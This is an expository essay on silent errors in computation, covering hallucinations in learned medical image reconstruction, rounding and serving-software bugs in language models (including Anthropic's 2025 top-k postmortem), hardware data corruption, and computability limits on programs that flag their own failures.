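Noise extends the problem beyond the null space. If a lesion changes the measurements by less than the noise does, a scan with the lesion and a scan without it can produce identical data. A model that reconstructs the lesion perfectly from such data will also add it to a healthy patient's image. Iagaru and colleagues study models whose outputs are realistic and agree with the data. They prove that if such a model recovers some barely visible detail very accurately, it also inserts that detail where it does not belong. They also prove that such a model cannot insert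 a false detail larger than the greatest distance between two realistic objects that could produce the same noisy measurements.

Their experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect of noise. They shrank images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained three networks to restore them, one without noise and two with different amounts of it. On the first 100 test images, the noise-free network restored the digits almost perfectly, with no invented details, even for 1, 3 and 4, which they had left out of its training. No two digits in the collection had the same small version, so the input did determine the answer. But the closest small versions differed by only 0.2 to 0.4, while the noise measured 0.3 or 0.6 on the same scale. The networks trained with noise sometimes returned a clean, well-formed wrong digit, more often at the higher noise level.

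### Can anyone predict which errors will be silent?

Gianni tried to predict silent failures before seeing any measurements of the objects. The quantity to be estimated, q, is the average density inside a small disc. An inference system reports an estimate of q, a spread s and a 95% interval of 1.96s on either side of the estimate. A separate detector combines several checks on the data. Gianni calls a trial blind if it ends in a silent failure, meaning that the interval misses the true q and the detector raises no alarm.

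As mentioned earlier, multiplying the rates of missed alarms and missed truths is exact in a correctly specified linear Gaussian model. In such a model, objects and noise both follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, measurements depend linearly on the object, and the system knows all of this correctly. Now add a fixed error δ to the object, and let e be the resulting shift in the gap between the true q and its estimate. Averaged over objects and noise,

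P(blind) = P(no alarm) × [Φ(−1.96 − e/s) + Φ(−1.96 + e/s)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The bracket is the probability that the interval misses the truth. The two probabilities multiply because, in this model, the remaining error of the best estimate is statistically independent of the measurements, and the alarm depends on nothing but the measurements.

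For an error in the null space and an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives these values:

| Shift in q, in units of s | Probability of a blind trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 93% |

This formula assumes that missing the truth and raising an alarm are independent, which may not hold in other settings. If an object is much denser than average, for example, the system pulls its estimate towards the average and so errs in a predictable direction. The same mismatch may show up in the data and set off the alarm, which would connect the two events. Learned systems are also non-linear, and their assumptions about objects are never exactly right. In Gianni's experiments, the product was close to the observed rate on average, but it did not rank the errors accurately enough to meet the standard he had set for calling the two events independent.

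The experiment used real CT images from a public collection, 2DeteCT, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The simulated scan of each image left out every ray that crossed a disc with a radius of seven pixels. The prior was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a list of 32 numbers. Two inference systems used this prior. The first, a Laplace approximation, finds the 32 numbers that best fit the measurements and estimates the uncertainty from how quickly the fit worsens as they change. The second, ensemble Kalman inversion, adjusts 200 candidate lists to fit the measurements and uses the spread of the results as its uncertainty.

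Both systems were overconfident about the hidden disc even on ordinary images. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 69% and 72% of the time, and Gianni had to make them more than twice as wide to reach 95%. He then prepared 240 errors, a quarter of them in the hidden disc. Most were small round inclusions or holes, and 48 were patches of foreign objects, such as figs, nuts and screws. He applied the product formula to linear approximations of the learned system to compute a risk score for each error, and locked the predictions with a cryptographic hash before running any trials. He then inserted each error into five test images with two draws of noise.

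Inclusions in the hidden disc never set off the learned systems' detectors. The Laplace system was confidently wrong about them in 53% of trials, and in 87% of trials with the densest inclusions. Gianni used rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the 240 errors with the observed order. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Predictor of blindness | Laplace system | Ensemble system |
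|---|---|---|
| Gianni's score, using the learned prior | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Physics-based score | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Size of the error's effect on q | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Whether the error is in the hidden disc | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The success criterion was 0.5, which a simple check of whether any ray reached the error would have met. The physics-based score, which uses the scanner's geometry and noise but one fixed interval width, did as well as the score that used the learned prior in detail. The physics-based score still depended partly on the network, because its noise model included the network's typical errors. A version without those errors scored 0.66 and 0.69. Even so, a map of what the scanner measured shows most of where a reconstruction could be silently wrong.

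Gianni also tested weak rays instead of missing ones. With moderately noisy rays through the centre, the intervals contained the true values as often as stated, on average, before any widening. Prior knowledge improved the ranking when the rays were least noisy, but a simple Gaussian prior helped as much as the learned one.

The exact numbers are uncertain. When Gianni repeated the main test with 20 images instead of five, counting only the blindness that the errors had added, the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.70. He simulated the restricted scans, tested one trained network on tiny images from one collection, and measured only a single average, so the study did not examine errors of shape. Slices from the same sample tubes appeared in both training and testing. Gianni is the only author, and he states that an AI assistant wrote the code and drafted the text under his direction. Others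 can rerun the deposited code, but nobody has yet repeated the study on independent objects. The null-space argument does not depend on these results, because it follows from Aδ = 0. Conformal methods widen the intervals until they cover the truth on ordinary images, but this does not protect against an unusual object where no ray reaches.

### False and missing anatomy

Concern about learned reconstruction in medicine goes back to *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019). The paper tested six networks for MRI and CT by searching for the tiny input changes that would do the most damage, adding small visible details such as playing-card symbols, and supplying more measurements than a network had trained on. Nearly invisible changes caused some networks to produce false structures that a doctor could not easily dismiss. One CT network,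 trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased all the added symbols. Three networks produced worse images when given more data. A network that did very well on one of the first two tests tended to do badly on the other.

Most of these failures happened because the network lost details that the measurements contained, not because of the null space. Antun and colleagues checked this by running a classical method on the same measurements, and it recovered the details. A wrong image alone does not show whether the network lost a detail or the measurements never contained it.

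Similar mistakes occurred without any deliberate attack in the fastMRI challenges, which are public contests in fast MRI reconstruction. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that all entries in the 2019 contest began to miss signs of disease at eightfold acceleration. The 2020 contest provided thousands of brain scans, and six radiologists compared the best entries with the full scans. One entry drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some models turned an abnormality into a normal structure, such as a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). This may be the worst kind of error because nothing in the image would prompt a radiologist to check it.

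These images had high average scores for structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of how closely two images match, because a false vessel covers few pixels. At fourfold acceleration, the leading entries did well, and radiologists sometimes saw no important difference between them. At eightfold acceleration, several radiologists said none of the images would be acceptable.

### Current reconstruction models

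Later research has not solved this problem. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) looked for tiny changes in raw MRI data that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of a knee or brain. They succeeded with both networks they tried, which are standard in research but several years old. For one network, the brain images with and without the attack had an average SSIM of 0.98, and they conclude that the usual quality scores can't reliably reveal such a line. They suggest that ordinary noise could have the same effect, but their experiment does not measure how often it would, because an algorithm searched for these changes and random noise is unlikely to match them.

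Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program that uses a learned model to reconstruct MRI images. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, features that come from the imaging process and not from the patient. Many artefacts are harmless, but in two patients new spots in the temporal lobes looked like possible lesions. Other scans from the same examinations showed that there were none. The study compared a short scan plus learned reconstruction with a standard scan, so it doesn't separate the network's effect from that of the shorter scan.

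Other clinical results are favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for routine brain and spine imaging. *Advancing MRI Reconstruction*, a 2025 review, describes a study of abdominal organs in which learned reconstruction cut imaging time by more than 85% with no significant difference in the number or size of the lesions found. These results are good evidence that learned reconstruction preserves common findings, but weaker evidence that it preserves rare ones, because a study with few unusual lesions can show no significant difference even if the model erases some of them.

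Image quality can also improve while the diagnosis gets worse. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, a 2024 study, learned reconstruction raised the average SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78 at fourfold acceleration and from 0.51 to 0.67 at eightfold, compared with a naive method. Yet diagnostic performance, measured with an automatic cancer detector, declined on the accelerated images. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, similarly warns that small faint lesions can become harder to see at very low radiation doses even though the measured noise looks good.

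The output also depends on the choice of network. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, published in 2025, compared two learned reconstruction methods. Three readers marked 72, 133 and 39 false tumours with the newer method, and 95, 166 and 71 with the older one. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two. Nobody yet knows how such differences affect patients. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, a systematic review from 2025, found no prospective study showing that products that reconstruct images from raw data affect patient outcomes.

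### Classical methods also fail

The null-space argument also applies to hand-written priors, which select one image from the many that fit the data and can select the wrong one. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) examined MRI images from a standard network and from total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours flat patches, and identified false structures in both sets of images.

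The evidence is divided on whether networks are more fragile than classical methods. Antun and colleagues found the classical methods stable, but they had designed each tiny change to harm the network, not the classical method. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared trained networks, untrained networks and classical methods, and found damaging changes for all of them. Methods with better overall image quality also recovered fine details better. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), networks were at least as robust as total-variation minimisation, even on artificial signals that the classical method provably recovers exactly when there is no noise.

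Buğday and colleagues, whose own networks were easy to disturb, say researchers have reached no consensus. The studies used different networks, data and attacks, so their findings may all be correct for the cases tested. Theory doesn't settle the matter either, partly because an accurate, stable network can exist that no algorithm can compute. But the claim that only learned methods break down has been hard to defend since 2021.

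The failures may still look different. A prior that favours flat patches tends to smooth away texture, an effect radiologists have long experience with. A network trained on brain images fills gaps with brain-like structure. Robustness comparisons usually measure the size of an error, so they miss this difference, which affects whether the person reading the scan becomes suspicious.

### Testing whether the scanner measured a detail

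The null space, which makes these errors undetectable, can also be used to find where they could be. Iagaru and colleagues describe how a doctor could test whether a cyst in a reconstruction is real. The doctor takes a patch of normal tissue from another scan and calculates the change that would replace the cyst with it. A program adds only the part of this change that lies in the null space, so the edited image agrees with the measurements about as well as the original. If the edited image looks realistic and the cyst has gone, the data do not determine whether the cyst is real. If the cyst remains, or the edit leaves obvious artefacts, the measurements support the cyst. The same procedure can add a tumour to healthy-looking tissue to check whether the model could have missed one.

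The test requires a known, linear A and a person who suspects a particular detail and can judge whether the edited image is realistic. A more automatic version searches a collection of scans for two different images that both fit the new measurements, but such pairs rarely exist in the fastMRI data, so the search usually returns nothing. An empty result means that the collection is too small, not that the reconstruction is safe. When the test shows that the data fit both a cyst and normal tissue, the doctor needs another measurement to decide between them, such as the extra scans that ruled out lesions in the two Deep Resolve Boost patients.

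## When does the machine compute something other than the trained model?

No program could have reconstructed the disc that Gianni hid from the X-rays, because the measurements held no information about it. But outputs can also be wrong when the data are sufficient and training has succeeded. A trained model is defined as a list of arithmetic steps on exact numbers, but a deployed model does these steps with rounded numbers, using software that engineers have rewritten for speed, on chips that occasionally malfunction.

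With f for the trained model and g for the target function, as before, write f* for the function that the machine really computes. Then

|f*(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f*(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)|.

Gaps in the training data and missing measurements add to the last term. Rounding, software bugs and faulty chips add to the term before it. Anyone who has the model's parameters can measure that earlier term without knowing g(x), by recomputing f(x) with a reference implementation (a slower, more trusted program for the same model) and comparing the results.

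### Rounding

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the number's scale. The machine rounds off whatever doesn't fit. The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, while bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps two or three.

The order in which a machine adds numbers can change the result, because the machine rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 10 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is exactly 10.16. Working from left to right, it gets 10.04, rounds that to 10.0, and repeats this with each small number, so it ends at 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, then 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2.

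A language model writes text by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the sum above is one token's score and a rival token scores 10.1. The rival scores higher than the first token under the first order of addition, but lower under the second. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the two orders produce different tokens. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the text can diverge too. The effect is milder when the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If these were the only two candidates, the first token's probability would be about 47.5% under the first order and 52.5% under the second.

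Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how language-model services give varying answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. The main reason it gives, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. The software can group its additions differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service. This differs from a common explanation, that the parallel units of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, which reorders the additions.

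When rounding changes which of two tokens with nearly equal scores a model picks, both answers may be right, since either token may start a good sentence. Rounding does more harm where something depends on exact arithmetic, such as a mathematical proof about a network or a program that requires two calculations of the same number to match.

### A shortcut that dropped the most probable token

The second kind of problem affected Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the problem and several attempts to fix it.

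Claude assigns a probability to each possible next token and then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, the program draws only from the most probable tokens, typically those whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. Finding those tokens is slow because it requires sorting a long list that is split across chips. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster operation that finds most of the highest values but may miss some near the bottom of the selection.

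The effect of missing a token depends on how likely the program was to pick it. The approximation seemed harmless because the program rarely picks the tokens in question. If the operation misses a token that has a 0.01% probability, the choice changes about once in 10,000 draws. If it misses one that has a 90% probability, the program must always choose among tokens that should together have appeared only 10% of the time.

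The trouble developed in these steps:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case.
2. They later traced the disappearance to mixed precision. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs those faster. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree. (In a simplified version, one step finds a maximum of 0.7512, another has rounded the same probability to 0.75, and a search for tokens that reach the maximum finds none.)
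3. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be missing.

The bug was hard to catch because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after user complaints that fitted the bug. It also did so for Sonnet 4, although engineers had not reproduced the bug there.

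Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It can write one odd word and still reach the right answer, so its benchmark score hardly changes even though users see a worse response. The scores were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Two other bugs degraded responses in the same weeks, which made the mixture of complaints confusing. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the other occasionally inserted stray characters, such as Thai ones, into English text.

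In response, Anthropic switched to an exact top-k, which had become fast enough, and standardised more of the calculation on 32 bits. It also built evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which reported how many requests the routing bug affected but not how many the top-k bug did, so outsiders can't tell how many answers the top-k bug made worse.

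### Errors in serving software

Most organisations that run open language models use a serving framework, a program that loads the model and handles many requests at high speed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected silent errors from the public bug reports of two popular frameworks, vLLM and SGLang. They studied the 70 that developers had already resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that looked normal. Other errors produced gibberish, different results for identical inputs, or malformed data that broke the next program in line. The causes were spread over every layer of the software:

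| Cause | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serving framework | 30.6% | Mistakes in how the engine schedules and compiles the work |
| Model implementation | 25.5% | The code describes the model's structure or settings incorrectly |
| Kernels | 24.5% | Bugs in the specialised routines that do the heavy arithmetic |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors pile up although the logic is correct |

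These shares fit a total of 98 labels better than 70 errors, so some errors probably count under more than one cause.

One precision error came from keeping a running total in bf16. A bf16 counter that goes up by one gets stuck at 256, because 257 needs nine significant bits and bf16 has only eight, so the machine rounds 257 back down to 256. This doesn't cause a crash.

Some layers of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, use only a limited window of recent text, and vLLM mistakenly applied this limit to all of them. The model's score on a common benchmark fell by nearly 30%, with no error or warning. In one arithmetic problem about a food order, the faulty version correctly worked out that the items cost $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The reference implementation got $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the mistake.

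### Comparing with a reference implementation

Developers compared the faulty framework with another one in about half of the 70 cases. Gu and colleagues built a system, Ekka, that automates this comparison and looks inside the model as well as at its final answer. It runs the same prompts through both programs and records what each component produces. Because the two programs may divide the work differently, a language model matches up the components and writes code to put their outputs into the same form. Ekka then has to decide whether a difference is a bug or ordinary rounding, for which it uses the error ratio

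R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + c).

Here X_T is the output of a component in the suspect framework, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures the error that rounding alone causes in that component. If that error is 0.02 and the suspect's output is also 0.02 from the full-precision output, R is about 1 and there is no reason for concern. If the suspect's output is 0.34 away, R is about 17, the value Ekka found at the faulty component in the Gemma 3 case.

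In correct implementations, 99% of ratios were below 1.41 for every model tested. In nine reproduced bugs, the ratio at the faulty component ranged from 3.1 to 1,094. Ekka sets the threshold at 1.5. It looks for the first component from which the ratio stays high, rather than the component with the largest ratio, because a faulty component passes its error on to everything after it. It ignores single spikes, which usually come from badly matched outputs.

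Ekka could name three suspects per attempt, and on 17 real bugs its first attempt included the faulty component 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 a case. Two general coding agents that used the same language model did worse. On the nine bugs for which Gu and colleagues give all the figures, Ekka succeeded 84% of the time and the agents 60% and 48%. Ekka also diagnosed four silent errors that developers had not yet explained, and the developers confirmed all four.

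The researchers could reproduce all 17 bugs on their own hardware, so these bugs were probably easier than average. Ekka needs a prompt that triggers the same divergence each time, so Anthropic's top-k bug, which could vanish when someone turned on debugging tools, would be difficult. Someone also has to suspect an error before Ekka can start looking for it.

Comparing two programs also fails to reveal a mistake that both contain. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted old bug reports to search for new bugs in PyTorch, a library on which many AI programs depend. They found 31 silent bugs, of which 74% had existed for more than three years. A standard check, which compares the results of running the same code on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, would have missed 96% of them. They count slow performance and misleading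 messages as silent bugs, so not all 31 cause wrong answers.

### How common are silent software errors?

An earlier survey, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), classified 929 bugs from five serving programs. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms and "silent error" only 1%, which seems to suggest that silent errors hardly matter.

The two studies selected their bugs differently. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of resolved bug reports, so their percentages describe reported bugs in general. Gu and colleagues searched for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage" and then removed irrelevant reports by hand. By design, their collection contains only silent errors, so it can't show what share of all bugs is silent.

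The definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues reserved "silent error" for hidden internal faults, such as a conversion tool that turned a damaged model file into a new one without a warning. They classed wrong or strange outputs separately as "unexpected output", which accounted for another 13% of symptoms. Many of these would be silent errors under Gu and colleagues' definition. Together, the two classes make up about 14% of symptoms, though some of the outputs were so garbled that any reader would notice.

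Both studies depend on bug reports, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher than in either sample. People report crashes because they interrupt work, but they may not notice a wrong answer that looks fine.

### Compression and flipped answers

Sometimes engineers change the function on purpose. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, often eight or four instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. With four bits, each parameter can take only 16 values (before scaling), and the program rounds each parameter to the nearest one. The compressed model computes a slightly different function, and people usually judge it by checking that its benchmark score has barely dropped.

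Comparing a model's accuracy before and after compression can miss most of the changes in its answers. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong but correctly answers 45 that it previously got wrong. Although 95 answers have switched between right and wrong, accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.5% because the gains nearly cancel the losses. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) describes this effect in compressed language models and calls the switched answers "flips".

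Flips matter to anyone who has checked the original model on particular cases, because a similar overall score doesn't mean that those cases still work. They are also easy to count, even without knowing which answers are right, because the original model's answers are available for any input. A changed answer may be an improvement, but tests of the original model no longer apply to that input.

Compression also makes ordinary bugs harder to notice, because developers expect a small loss of accuracy and may blame compression for a loss that a bug caused. In one bug collected by Gu and colleagues, a Qwen 3 model in a four-bit format lost accuracy because numbers overflowed, growing too large for the space available. In another, the software loaded 16-bit parameters for a Llama model without compressing them, although the rest of the calculation was designed for eight-bit ones.

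### Faulty chips

Even correct software can give wrong results on a defective chip. This silent data corruption can come from manufacturing defects, ageing parts or radiation, and may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training a Llama 3 model, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

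Computer memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal whether stored data have changed. The common type corrects one wrong bit and detects two. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), it misses three or more wrong bits, errors on unprotected connections, and errors in the computation itself. For example, if a faulty circuit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the code can check that the 5 is stored correctly but not that the sum is right.

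The damage depends heavily on which bit is wrong. In bf16, flipping exponent bit j (counting from zero) multiplies or divides a number by 2^(2^j), which is a factor of 256 for bit 3 and 65,536 for bit 4. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits while training a small language model, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flips in the three highest exponent bits produced "not a number" values, which are easy to notice because they can halt training. Flips in bits 3 and 4 were harder to notice because the model kept running, but with a higher error.

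Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard in training, can hide a fault. The program calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each parameter. If the gradient's size exceeds a limit τ, the program shrinks the whole gradient, multiplying it by τ divided by that size. If a fault makes the size infinite, this factor is zero, so the program discards the gradient from that batch of data and continues without an error message. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in training spread over thousands of chips, one faulty chip could waste a step for all of them, though they experimented with only one chip.

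### Measurements on defective machines

Most studies simulate faults, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 real machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. Two healthy machines would then produce identical results, so any difference comes from the fault.

The first test compared the outputs of individual parts of the model. Twelve of the 15 machines produced wrong values, at very different rates. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values from one type of component were wrong on average, while another machine had fewer than one wrong value in 100 trillion. Errors came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100. The effect on each training step was much smaller. In the worst step on any machine, the error in the gradient was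 5.1% of the gradient's size.

Next, they let the errors accumulate by training models from scratch. The models' parameters gradually diverged between faulty and healthy machines, but the training loss (the error on the training data, which engineers watch for signs of trouble) was nearly identical. Someone watching only the loss would have missed even a machine that made errors throughout training.

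Finally, they trained an existing model further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, but many of the individual answers differed, much like the flips after compression. On a mathematics test, one faulty machine's model scored 36.9% and the healthy machine's scored 37.2%, yet the two disagreed on 36.8% of the questions. Shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy machine changed even more answers, 56.8%. Training is sensitive to any small disturbance, and most hardware faults did no more harm than a new random order.

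The exception was one machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training for one task, and the finished model got every question wrong. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. A test before release would catch a model with zero accuracy, but the milder cases would probably pass. The study used fairly small models on single machines, and measuring the models' internal values slowed the chips down, which made the faults rarer.

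### Faults that fade and faults that persist

The faults that cause the largest jumps in the loss during training are not the ones with the most lasting effects, so an alarm based on sudden jumps could miss lasting faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in different parts of two small language models during training and measured both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end.

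In each attention layer, the model computes queries and keys, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and values, which carry the content that these weights combine. Faults in the values made the loss jump, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest error at the end. This is because the model converts query and key scores into weights between 0 and 1, so even a very wrong score produces a weight in the normal range. The model then attends to the wrong tokens without producing any unusually large numbers, and its parameters adjust to the mistake during training.

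Xia and colleagues therefore compute queries and keys twice and repeat the step if the results differ. Elsewhere in this part of the calculation, they check for unusual changes in size. They protect the gradients by temporarily multiplying them by 2^15. Small numbers have many zeros among their exponent bits, and flipping one of those zeros to a one makes the number larger. After scaling, more of the important exponent bits are ones, so a flip tends to shrink the number, which does less harm. The scheme added 1.7% to one model's training time and 6.8% to another's, and kept the final loss close to that of a fault-free run.

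The size monitor is weak on its own. When only ten numbers were corrupted, it caught 17 of 48 faults in one model and 7 of 48 in the other. Computing something twice works only if the fault does not repeat. A permanently damaged circuit could give the same wrong result both times, and only repeating the computation on a different chip would reveal the error.

Altenbernd and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation: if the parameters suddenly change much more than usual, the program repeats the step. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, this restored the error to its fault-free level and slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the fault off during the repeat, and on a defective chip it might recur. They also found that faults in the backward pass, where training computes the gradients, did far more harm than faults in the forward pass, where the model computes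 its outputs. Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from both. The experiments corrupted different things, single instructions in one case and up to 100,000 numbers at a time in the other. Both also used far more faults than a data centre would normally see, so neither comparison of the two passes necessarily holds for real hardware.

All three studies concern training, where later steps can repair some of the damage. Once a model is in use, there are no later training steps to correct a wrong number, and it can go straight into an answer. Altenbernd and colleagues cite an experiment in which random bit flips during use significantly degraded the outputs of several kinds of language model, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

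## Can a program be right on almost every input and give no warning on the rest?

For some target functions, no program returns the right value on every input, so replacing a faulty chip, repairing a compiler or collecting more training data cannot remove every error. Mathematicians have worked out how close a program can come to computing these functions correctly, and when it can flag the inputs on which it fails.

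### A question that no program always answers

The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year could still stop later.

The proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops goes back to work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. If a program H always gave the right answer, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops on its own text. D would then loop forever if H returned "stops", and stop if H returned "runs forever". When run on its own text, D would do the opposite of whatever H returned about it, so H would be wrong about D, contradicting the assumption that H is always right.

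This yes-or-no problem is undecidable, which means that no program answers it correctly on every input. The set of programs that stop is still computably enumerable, so a program can list its members. The listing program runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and writes down each one when it stops. If a program has not appeared on the list yet, it may run forever or it may stop later, and there is no way to tell which from the list.

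To measure how often a program is right, number the possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. The density of a set is the share of the numbers below n that belong to it, as n grows without limit. The even numbers have density 1/2. The powers of 2 have density 0, although there are infinitely many of them, because only 20 of the first million numbers are powers of 2. "Almost every input" will mean a set of density 1. (These inputs are whole numbers or text, which a program can read exactly. Inexact real numbers cause further problems.)

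### Four ways to be right almost everywhere

Astor and colleagues compare four kinds of program. All four return the right answer on a set of inputs of density 1, but they differ in what may happen on the others.

| Kind of computation | What may happen on the remaining inputs |
|---|---|
| Coarse | The program always answers, but the answer may be wrong |
| Generic | The program is never wrong, but it may run forever |
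| Dense | The program may be wrong or run forever |
| Effectively dense | The program is never wrong, and where it has no answer it stops and announces that |

A coarse program's failures are silent wrong outputs. A generic program has none, but a waiting user can't tell whether an answer is coming. Dzhafarov and Igusa write in *Notions of Robust Information Coding* (2014) that a generic computation "never lies, but might not halt", while a coarse one "always halts, but might lie". Only an effectively dense program, which I will call an announcing program, warns its users. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls problems that have such a program "almost decidable".

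Replacing every abstention in an announcing program with an endless loop makes it generic, and replacing every abstention with a fixed guess makes it coarse. Generic and coarse programs are both dense. No other implications hold among the four kinds of program.

A problem can have a coarse solution and no generic one. *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2010) gives a short example. It numbers all the programs that list numbers. For each e, the first number larger than e² that program e lists, if there is one, goes into a set S. Then S has at most e members below e², so its density is 0, and a program that always answers "no" to "is n in S?" is right on almost every input. But every infinite list produced by a program contains a member of S. A generic program would have to answer "no", correctly, for almost every number, and a program could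 then list those numbers, giving an infinite list with no member of S, which is impossible.

Conversely, a problem can have a program that is never wrong and answers on almost every input, but no program that always answers and is right on almost every input. Jockusch and Schupp construct such a problem by building two non-overlapping lists that together contain almost every number, and asking whether n is on the second. A program that waits for n to turn up on either list never gives a wrong answer. To defeat a program that always answers, they wait until it has answered for a batch of numbers not yet on either list, then put each number on the list that makes the answer wrong. They repeat this against every such program, so each one is wrong on a share of inputs that does not shrink to zero. Using a problem of the first type for even inputs and one of the second type for odd inputs gives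 a problem that has a dense solution but neither a coarse nor a generic one.

### Why announcing can be impossible

A problem can even have both a coarse and a generic solution but no announcing one. Jockusch and Schupp proved that some computably enumerable set A of density 1 has no computable subset of density 1. (A set is computable if some program correctly decides, for every number, whether it is in the set.) Deciding whether a number n is in A is such a problem.

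1. A program that always answers "yes" is wrong only outside A, on a set of density 0. This is a coarse solution.
2. A program that lists A and answers "yes" when n appears is never wrong, and it answers for every member of A. This is a generic solution.
3. Suppose there were also an announcing program. Let Y be the set of numbers for which it answers "yes". Since the program always stops, Y is computable. Since it is never wrong, Y is a subset of A. Its abstentions have density 0, and so do its "no" answers, which are all outside A. That leaves density 1 for Y, so Y is a computable subset of A with density 1, and A has no such subset.

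To build A, Jockusch and Schupp divide the positive whole numbers into groups: the odd numbers (half of all numbers), those divisible by 2 but not by 4 (a quarter), those divisible by 4 but not by 8 (an eighth), and so on. They use each group to defeat one program that might compute a forbidden subset. They hold back from A at least half of the group's members up to some limit, add members beyond the limit to A one by one, and wait for the program to reject every number they have held back.

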